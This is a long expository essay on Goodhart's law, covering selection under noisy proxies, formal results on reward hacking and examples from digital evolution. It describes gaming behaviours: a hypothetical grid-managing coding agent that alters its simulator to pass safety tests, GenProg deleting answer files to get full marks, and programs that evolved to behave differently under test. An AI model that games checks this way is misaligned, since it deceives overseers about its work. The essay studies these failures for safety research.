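Luck explains only the first of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identify behind Goodhart's law. In this mechanism, which they call regressional, selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It calls this form the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule, while Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided. Both claims are right because Bayes' rule corrects the designers' estimate of what they have got but does not give them what a perfect test would have found. In the numerical example, a perfect test would have given a gain of 1.75 in the trait instead of 1.57.

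In the second form, called extremal, selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relationship between score and trait no longer holds. People may have fitted a simple rule to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a curve, and the error becomes large only in extreme cases. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as it does when the wind exceeds a gauge's design limit. A test ceiling is this kind of change. In the worked example, each extra point of score corresponds to the same gain in the trait up to *c*, and to no gain beyond it. No amount of data from weaker candidates would reveal this change. Repeating the test reduces luck but doesn't raise the ceiling, so more precise scores don't solve the problem.

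In the causal form, someone acts on the score, or on something connected with it, and breaks the link that made the score informative. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Marks may go up on two tests, but marks on one become a worse predictor of marks on the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that scores answers may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Training against that score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

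The fourth form is adversarial and involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves this form out of its predictions because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their score deliberately. It warns that its results may not hold for models that can.

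Manheim and Garrabrant note that these forms often occur together, and developers may meet several in one project. For example, far above the ceiling, the test has already failed in the extremal way. A programmer who tunes a model to the test's format in that region adds the causal form.

### Errors with thin and heavy tails

The harm from very strict selection depends largely on how common huge errors are. Suppose the score is *T* + *X*, where *T* is the true value and *X* is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, as it does under a power law such as 1/*x*³. Normally distributed errors are thin-tailed, and very large ones are so rare that they can practically be ignored.

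If *T* and *X* are both normal and independent, a very high score usually comes from a high trait and some luck. With the variances used above, the trait accounts for about 80% of the score however high the cut-off is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more generally that stricter selection can raise the average trait without limit if the trait has no upper bound and the error is independent of the trait and has a sufficiently thin tail.

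Heavy tails change this because a very high score is then much more likely to come from one huge error than from a high trait. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a bug in the test that adds 100 points to its score, regardless of its trait. For all other candidates, the score equals the trait exactly. If the designers keep every candidate that scores above 3, which is about one in 690, the average trait among them is 3.06. If they raise the cut-off to 4, they keep about one in 7,600, and the average trait drops to about 1. With a cut-off of 5, nearly all the remaining candidates exploit the bug, and the average trait is 0.01, barely better than choosing at random. This error cannot exceed 100, so it is not strictly heavy-tailed, and neither is any error on a test with a maximum score. But it behaves like a heavy-tailed error over the range that matters.

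Repeated selection can reach the same result even if no single round is strict. Suppose the designers keep the top 10% in each round, and offspring inherit the bug. Candidates with the bug always get through, so their share of the population grows from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1%, 10% and then 100%. If lineages do not mix, the population's average trait rises from 0 to about 1.75, 3.5 and 4.8 in the first three rounds. It falls back to 0 in the fourth, because the candidates with the bug were never selected for the trait. Selection on the trait could then resume if candidates with the bug still get different scores. If the bug gives full marks, the whole population is at the ceiling and the test cannot rank them.

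El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases in which error and trait are independent. With normal errors, the correlation between score and trait among the survivors falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the trait's, their approximation suggests that the correlation holds up until the designers keep fewer than about four candidates in a million. Even then, the survivors' average trait keeps rising. The correlation falls because nearly all survivors score just above the cut-off, and luck explains much of the remaining difference in their scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form of the law.

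An exponentially distributed error is a borderline case. If the trait has an upper limit, the survivors' average trait rises and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. With a power-law error, that average rises at first, then falls back to its level before any selection. During the fall, score and trait are negatively correlated among the survivors, because the average size of a power-law error grows in proportion to the minimum needed to survive. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is proportional to 1/*x*³ and the cut-off is a score of 20. A candidate with a trait of 0 needs an error of at least 20 to survive. Such errors average 30, so its average score if it survives is 30. A candidate with a trait of 1 needs an error of at least 19. Those average 28.5, so its average score if it survives is 29.5.

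El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this case. If score and trait have a correlation of 0.9, designers should not select more strictly than the top 49%, and to select the top 1% safely they need a correlation of 0.99995. Applied generally, the rule would forbid most selection that people do, but it assumes that the trait has an upper limit and the error has a power-law tail. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also gave the trait a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, selection did harm only when it kept about one candidate in four million. The rule of thumb would have put the limit at about one in 256. If the trait has the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide among the very best candidates. How strictly designers can safely select therefore depends on how exceptional the best candidates are, as well as how large the errors can get.

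### When the error depends on the trait

The reassuring results about thin tails assume that the error is independent of the trait. Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to fail in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it for the case where trait and error are jointly normal. Let *a* be the variance of the trait, *b* the variance of the error and *k* their covariance. The average trait of candidates above a high cut-off *m* is then approximately

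m(a + k) / (a + b + 2k)

If the trait varies more than the error, raising the cut-off is guaranteed to raise the average trait among the selected candidates. Otherwise, it can lower it. For example, when the trait has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the average trait falls by a quarter of a point for every point that the designers add to the cut-off. This happens even though both distributions have thin tails, because the candidates with the largest positive errors tend to have the least of the trait.

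The error can be dangerous even if it averages zero at every level of the trait. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, candidates whose trait lies between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates have no error. Among candidates that score above 4, those with a trait between −1 and 1 outnumber those with a trait above 4 by more than 500 to 1. Kwa and colleagues state that the average trait of candidates above the cut-off returns to 0 as the cut-off rises. It should approach 1, because candidates with a trait near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass than others in the range. Their point still holds, since the average would have grown without limit under normal errors that were independent of the trait.

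El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the trait, but has a heavier tail for candidates with less of the trait. As selection becomes stricter, the average trait among those selected falls without limit. However, in one example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, where large errors occur mostly among candidates with little of the trait, a lighter tail makes the average fall to its minimum faster.

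A test ceiling creates a dependence of this kind. In the worked example, the error is the score minus *T*. Above *c*, each extra unit of the trait adds nothing to the score, so the error falls by one unit. The theorem about thin-tailed errors therefore does not apply, although both *T* and *G* are normal. When the population's average is exactly at the ceiling, keeping the top 10% raises the trait by 0.63, and even the strictest possible selection in that round could raise it by only about 0.80. If judges mark down answers they can't follow, the error grows in size faster than the trait does, so the score falls as the trait rises and selection removes the best candidates.

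Evidence from real systems also suggests that dependence between errors and quality matters. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained on human judgements and used to score other models. They scored thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked normally distributed. This suggests thin-tailed errors but doesn't prove them, because the most extreme scores may belong to texts that nobody sampled. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had reported that training too hard against a reward model makes the true quality of the answers decline, which should not happen if the errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, but they acknowledge that the reward models in that paper may have had heavier tails.

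A measure can correlate well with true value across all candidates and still select a poor one, as a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows. They drew 100,000 settings for a simple recommender system and scored each by the satisfaction of a simulated user, using a measure that underestimated how far past recommendations would shift the user's preferences. The measure's correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8, but the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986. The best available setting had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

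*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from this mathematics that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimisation. The first claim is persuasive if developers have only the proxy, because the turning point depends on rare errors and on how they relate to an unmeasured trait. The paper also says that serious harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, but the theorems don't establish this, since they allow unlimited gains under some assumptions and a collapse under others. Developers who have a held-out test that still registers the trait can also watch for the turning point during optimisation, even if they could not have predicted it.

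## Formal results on when a proxy can be optimised safely

Designers without a held-out test would like a guarantee before they start, such as a proof that raising the proxy can never lower the trait. Several papers on reinforcement learning show when such guarantees exist. A reward function assigns a number to each action a system might take in each situation, or to the outcome. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and it is stochastic if it leaves some choices to chance. The true reward is the reward function that would measure exactly what the designers want.

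### Proxies that can never be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the strictest standard. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, no training path can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

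This safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on a random nine days out of ten. It averages 0.9 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, which earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The worse policy therefore scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward. They prove that when every stochastic policy is available, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two functions is constant.

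A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore increases fastest in one direction in the space of these frequencies. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a change is always possible if the system can mix its actions in any proportion. Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

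A finite list of policies allows more. The proof for three policies, A, B and C, is easiest to follow with some invented numbers:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| A on one day in five, otherwise C | 3.6 | 6 |

The proxy gives B and C the same reward, but it ranks no pair of the first three policies in the wrong order, so a developer can safely use it to choose among them. Adding the mixed policy in the last row makes the proxy hackable, because it ranks this policy above B. Adding only mixtures of B and C would have been harmless, because they all have a proxy reward of 5.

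Skalse and colleagues show that an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists for any true reward and any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently. They gradually change the true reward towards a function that reverses one of its rankings. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so a proxy taken at the first tie fails to distinguish some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it reverses no rankings. The choice of such proxies may be narrow. In a world with two situations and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could tie only one particular pair of the four deterministic policies without becoming constant.

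They concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a misranked pair of policies even if the difference between them is tiny or training would never reach either one. For example, a proxy for washing dishes might give no reward to a robot that solved climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to do that. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a proxy will fail or how badly.

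### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more about the proxy's flaws. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but all of them compete for limited resources. The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others, and the system eventually reaches the highest possible proxy score.

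Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the other two at 6 each, for a total of 16. The squares then add up to 80, so revenue and engagement can rise to about 3.7 each without reducing the other two, which brings the total to about 19.5. Raising them further requires reducing diversity and well-being. When the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each, the other two are at zero, and the total has fallen to about 14.1.

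Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for an attribute the proxy includes.

How much harm this does depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with only two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The true value is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x*, and resources limit the two to

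2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. If the system maximises happiness alone, the result depends on the lowest level that beauty can reach:

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The system gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness, because the proxy puts no value on beauty at all.

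Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which losses like this have no limit. For each level *u*, take all the states that the resources allow and whose true value is at least *u*, ignoring the lower bounds on the attributes. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that this set is closed and bounded for every *u*. In other words, nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever without the true value falling below *u*. If and only if this condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute can push the true value below any level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

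The argument starts from the highest proxy score among states worth at least *u*, which exists by compactness. If an omitted attribute can still fall at that point, the system can use the freed resources to raise its score further. Every state with that higher score is worth less than *u*, so a system that keeps raising its score ends up with a value below *u*.

### A dispute over the condition

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because the theorem applies only if the lower bounds are low enough, which Compactness does not guarantee. In the example, suppose beauty cannot fall below zero, and happiness and beauty both start at 2. Maximising happiness, the proxy, then raises the true value from 4 to 4.25, even though Compactness holds.

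Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any true value with a lower limit. Replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1, doesn't change the ranking of states or the state the system ends up in, but Compactness no longer holds.

The second objection is convincing if the question is whether optimisation makes things worse, since putting different numbers on the same ranking shouldn't change the answer. It is less damaging to the theorem, which is about unlimited losses. Such losses are impossible anyway if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

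Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then cannot lead to a best state, because it drives all the omitted attributes to their minimums. Actual Balance is stricter, requiring that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

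In the example with a minimum of zero for beauty, Minimal Balance holds wherever the system starts. Actual Balance holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, because the starting value of 6 is higher than any value possible without beauty. It fails if both start at 2.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it gives designers a question they can try to answer. A company training a model to write code that passes tests might ask whether code that passed every test but was as insecure as possible would be worse than the code it has now. If so, the company shouldn't maximise the test score without limit. Designers can answer this by comparing the two cases, without putting a number on security.

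Like the original theorems, Neth's results describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there. The true value may rise for a long time before it falls, and designers who stop early enough may never see the fall.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that designers can reach the best state by changing the proxy during optimisation. At each stage, the proxy should include the attributes whose increase adds the most and the least true value for the resources used, while the others stay constant. Neth objects that this requires designers to measure every attribute and its effect on the true value, and designers who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

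### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path that optimisation takes as well as its endpoint. They again represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Each policy is a point, and the possible policies together fill a solid shape with flat sides and corners. The true reward and the proxy are two directions in this space, and the angle θ between them measures how much they differ.

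Suppose a walker starts in the middle of a walled field where the proxy reward rises fastest to the east and the true reward rises fastest 60° north of east. The walker follows the proxy and heads due east, so each metre adds one unit of proxy reward and half a unit of true reward. Then the walker meets a wall that runs south-east. The fastest way to keep going east is to follow the wall, where each metre still adds 0.71 units of proxy reward but takes away 0.26 units of true reward.

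The same argument holds in more dimensions. As long as the angle is below 90° and the policy is away from the walls, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. At a wall, optimisation has to change direction, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. A larger angle between proxy and true reward makes this more likely. So does stronger optimisation, because the path meets more walls and turns further from the proxy's direction each time. But the true reward doesn't have to fall. If the wall had run only 20° south of east, the walker would have gained 0.17 units of true reward per metre along it.

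Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxies in small simulated worlds, including square grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and worlds with random connections between up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This figure depends on how they chose the worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real AI systems. But the experiments show that the pattern can occur without a clever system or a deliberately bad proxy.

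They also derive a rule for when to stop. Designers need an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

In the field, the proxy's direction has a length of 1, so the walker stops when the gain per metre falls below sin 60°, or about 0.87. Going due east gains 1 per metre, so the walker continues. Following the south-east wall gains only 0.71, so the walker stops. Following the 20° wall would gain 0.94, and the walker could safely go on. On the fastest path, the gain per metre never rises, so the walker has no reason to start again later.

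The rule is cautious because designers know the size of the angle but not which way the true reward lies. If it lay 60° south of east, following the south-east wall would add 0.97 units per metre, and stopping would lose that gain. In the simulations, the rule prevented the fall in every case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. That is a large loss given that about four-fifths of the experiments showed no fall to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

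The rule also fails if the designers set θ smaller than the real angle, and the result may then be as bad as if they had optimised without stopping. For large systems, estimating the frequencies also takes a lot of resources, and the estimates are noisy.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much the designers must tell a very capable system about what they want. Their results concern rewards that depend only on outcomes, such as a reward for curing cancer by any method. The designers fix the proxy in advance. The system then learns how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

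Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V* that lies between two baselines. The first is the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of the designers' wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the value of the world after a very capable system has pursued an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be far worse.

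To keep the expected value at or above *V*, the proxy has to carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

Here *q* is the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation, and *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. With *V* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.001, the part in square brackets is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Each choice a person makes between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million choices.

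The division by *p* arises because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. The system will choose the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, and any single safe outcome may be out of reach, so the proxy needs to put many safe outcomes at the top of its ranking. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designers need about a million safe outcomes there.

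Marklund and colleagues think the real numbers are much larger. They imagine a coding agent that manages the software of an electricity grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent raises the limits and alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but there are too many others to list. As an illustration rather than a measurement, they suggest that describing a single safe outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes.

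The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad gives no information about a slightly different blackout. People and reward models do generalise from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same reward, and they argue that the bound stays about as large, provided that similar outcomes are usually possible or impossible together. If a group is so broad that some member is nearly always possible, such as all the ways of running the grid much as people run it now, *p* is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. Whether safe proxies need an impractical amount of information therefore depends on how finely one has to divide outcomes, which the theorem doesn't settle. The theorem also doesn't cover designers who correct the proxy while the system is running.

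Their other main result is more encouraging. Suppose the system starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, and optimisation only reweights their probabilities in proportion to exp(λ × expected proxy reward), where λ is the optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy contains no more than that amount and, when optimised at some positive λ, improves on the uninformed policies. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

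The Price equation helps to explain this. At very low optimisation pressure, the average true reward grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy across the starting policies. Even a poor proxy can have a positive covariance with the true reward, and its worst errors matter little while the system rarely acts on them. At high pressure, the system chooses whatever scores best, so an error at the top of the ranking can determine what it chooses. A less capable system can therefore get more value from a poor proxy than a very capable one. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, not how to find them or how large the improvement will be.

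### What these results imply for a test ceiling

Most of these results are about a fixed proxy that is wrong somewhere. A ceiling is only one such error, and in some respects a mild one, because a test that gives full marks to everything above a certain level creates ties but does not reverse any rankings. If every system on a finite list has one fixed level of the trait, the test is therefore unhackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

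This changes when performance varies from task to task. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 20, but the marker can't distinguish anything above 10 from a 10. One model produces work of quality 20 nine times out of ten and of quality 5 the rest of the time, so its true average is 18.5 but its average mark is 9.5. Another model always produces work of quality 10 and is always marked 10. The second model scores higher, although its work is much worse on average. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which a step-shaped proxy ranks staying put above a gamble with a higher true reward. Selection at a ceiling may therefore favour systems that reliably reach it over systems that usually go far beyond it but sometimes fall short.

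Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems do not apply directly to a measure with a ceiling, because they assume that the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes. A ceiling can even help. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, and the measure of happiness stops at 3, the system can get full marks with 3 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. The total of 5 is better than the 4.25 from maximising happiness without a ceiling. The score still does not include beauty, but once happiness reaches 3, the system cannot raise its score by sacrificing beauty.

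The protection disappears if gaming skill still raises the score and draws on the same resources as the trait. Any part of the trait above the ceiling is then like an omitted attribute, and full optimisation will remove it.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule works well if the score is flat above the ceiling, because the gain drops to zero and the designers stop. If skill at gaming the test still raises the score, stopping in time depends on the designers' estimate of θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive but accurate evaluation, such as expert judgement. That evaluation may also have a ceiling for systems that are better than the experts. An estimate from weaker systems could easily be too small, because it comes from the range in which the score still followed the trait.

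Limiting optimisation to that range would be safer, but it would give up the superhuman performance that designers may want. The alternative is to replace the test. Neth defends people who "move the goalposts" each time an AI system passes a benchmark, arguing that they are updating an imperfect proxy. Neth also suggests a modest rule for optimisation in general, to stop when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. To follow it, people only need to know whether the latest system is better or worse than the one before. That can be much easier than grading either system, as with chess engines, which can play each other.

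## Evolution under a human fitness function and evolution without one

For decades, researchers who breed programs have been finding faults in their proxies and replacing them. Lehman and colleagues collected these researchers' stories from two kinds of digital evolution. Engineers who want a particular result mostly use artificial selection, in which a fitness function determines which candidates breed. Researchers who study how life evolves mostly use digital natural selection, which has no target. Many of the stories are about fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, but one is about programs that evolved a way past a check on them without being selected for any target.

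### Fitness functions and their repairs

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. He scored each creature on its average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of which turned somersaults to keep going. When a rigid pole topples, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so a taller creature could score higher without controlling its joints. Sims fixed the problem by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

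Peter Krcah, who bred creatures to jump, found that fixing his scoring rule once was not enough. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This typically produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then switched to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now seemed to jump almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw that they were made of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung into the air as the body turned over. Lehman and colleagues do not report a rule that closed this loophole.

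GenProg is a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs, using the number of tests a program passes as its fitness function. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate full marks, whether or not it worked.

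When researchers limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In all these cases, the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behaviour, and eventually got properly repaired programs.

Sometimes the score was accurate, but candidates could earn it without the ability the researchers wanted. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks that could learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. Evolution produced high-scoring networks that ignored nearly everything they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of what had last been rewarded. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

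Errors in simulators can be harder to find because they may appear only in extreme conditions. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier, and almost immediately got solutions with nearly perfect scores. The solutions applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, since the calculation worked for ordinary forces and failed only at the extreme forces that selection had favoured.

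Fixing the test does not always solve the problem. William Punch worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

In each of these cases, somebody found the fault by looking at the result. Krcah watched his creatures fall over. Another experiment evolved an optical system with a lens over 20 metres thick, which anyone could see was unrealistic. When Marc Schoenauer evolved models of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, the scores were excellent, but a specialist saw at once that the rock formations were implausible. If a system's work is too advanced for anyone to inspect, a suspiciously high score may be the only warning, but a real breakthrough would also score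 highly.

The stories cannot show how often fitness functions fail. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising results on mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose fitness functions had worked the first time had no surprise to report. Based on impression rather than a count, Lehman and colleagues believe that selecting for something other than what one intended is probably the most common surprise in the field.

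### A check that programs evolved to pass

Charles Ofria's experiment used programs that copied themselves, with no score for doing anything well. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to prevent this improvement so that he could study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

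Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else. No program needed to know that it was in a test, because mutants that happened to halt on those inputs survived while the system deleted other fast replicators.

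Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose slowly, because programs had evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. If it passed, its descendants could benefit from the task for as long as they went untested or passed by chance.

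Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any program, as it ran, that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. He was now measuring how programs behaved in the normal environment, so he no longer had to infer it from a test. Such a check is possible only if the tester can observe the behaviour directly, which here meant counting copies.

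Gaming occurred even without a fitness function. Under natural selection, a check is part of the environment, and organisms with a heritable way of getting past it leave more descendants.

### Selecting hens one at a time or by the cage

Selection can also go wrong in animals, even when the measure is accurate. An egg farmer who wants as many eggs as possible from each cage might breed from the hens that lay the most. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023) explains that these hens also tend to be the most aggressive, and peck or even cannibalise the others.

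Suppose nine gentle hens in a cage lay 200 eggs each (the numbers here are invented). An aggressive hen lays 20 more but makes each of its eight cage mates lay 5 fewer. In a cage with one aggressive hen, that hen lays 220 eggs and the others lay 195 each, so the farmer breeds from the aggressive one. When all nine hens are aggressive, each gains 20 eggs but loses 40 to its cage mates' aggression. Each then lays 180 eggs, 10% fewer than the gentle hens did, even though the farmer picked the best layer in every round.

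The alternative is to select whole cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982. Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, close to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because the hens lived longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the daily laying rate rose from 52% to 68%.

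Muir compared these hens with unselected ones, so the experiment doesn't show what selecting individual hens would have done. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment on Japanese quail that compared the two kinds of selection. Researchers bred two lines for weight at six weeks, with limited access to food. In one line they considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight, and in the other they also counted the effect on the birds around it. After 23 rounds, the line bred with the wider measure was gaining about half a gram per round. The other line had gained nothing, and more of its birds were dying. The harm its birds did to each other had cancelled out the direct genetic gains.

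*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports the same result in the small plant *Arabidopsis*, where selecting groups for leaf area worked but selecting individual plants did not. Tiokhin and colleagues argue that universities make the farmer's mistake when they hire scientists for their individual publications and ignore how much those scientists help or harm their colleagues.

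Each hen's egg count was accurate, with no gaming by the hens and no ceiling that hid the best layers, but it left out the eggs that other hens failed to lay because of her. A group's total reflects those losses, but selecting on it can only favour groups whose differences pass to their offspring, and it requires enough groups to choose between.

### Survival needs no tester

Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021) write in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* that the criteria for fitness in nature are implicit, and that organisms survive and reproduce by any means available. A better organism can leave more descendants without anyone recognising that it is better.

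This makes selection without a target sensitive to differences that no tester could see. Suppose a variant in a very large population leaves 1% more offspring than the rest. If it starts as one individual in a million, it will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. An observer who watched a few hundred individuals for one generation could not detect the advantage. Selection without a target also has no answer key that could contain errors, and no judge who might fail to follow what the organism is doing.

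But traits can still stop growing. A hare that already escapes every fox will not leave more offspring if it runs faster. In terms of the Price equation, running speed no longer covaries with the number of offspring. No tester imposed this limit, but it has the same effect on running speed as a test ceiling. The limit can also rise, since faster foxes would make the hare's speed matter again.

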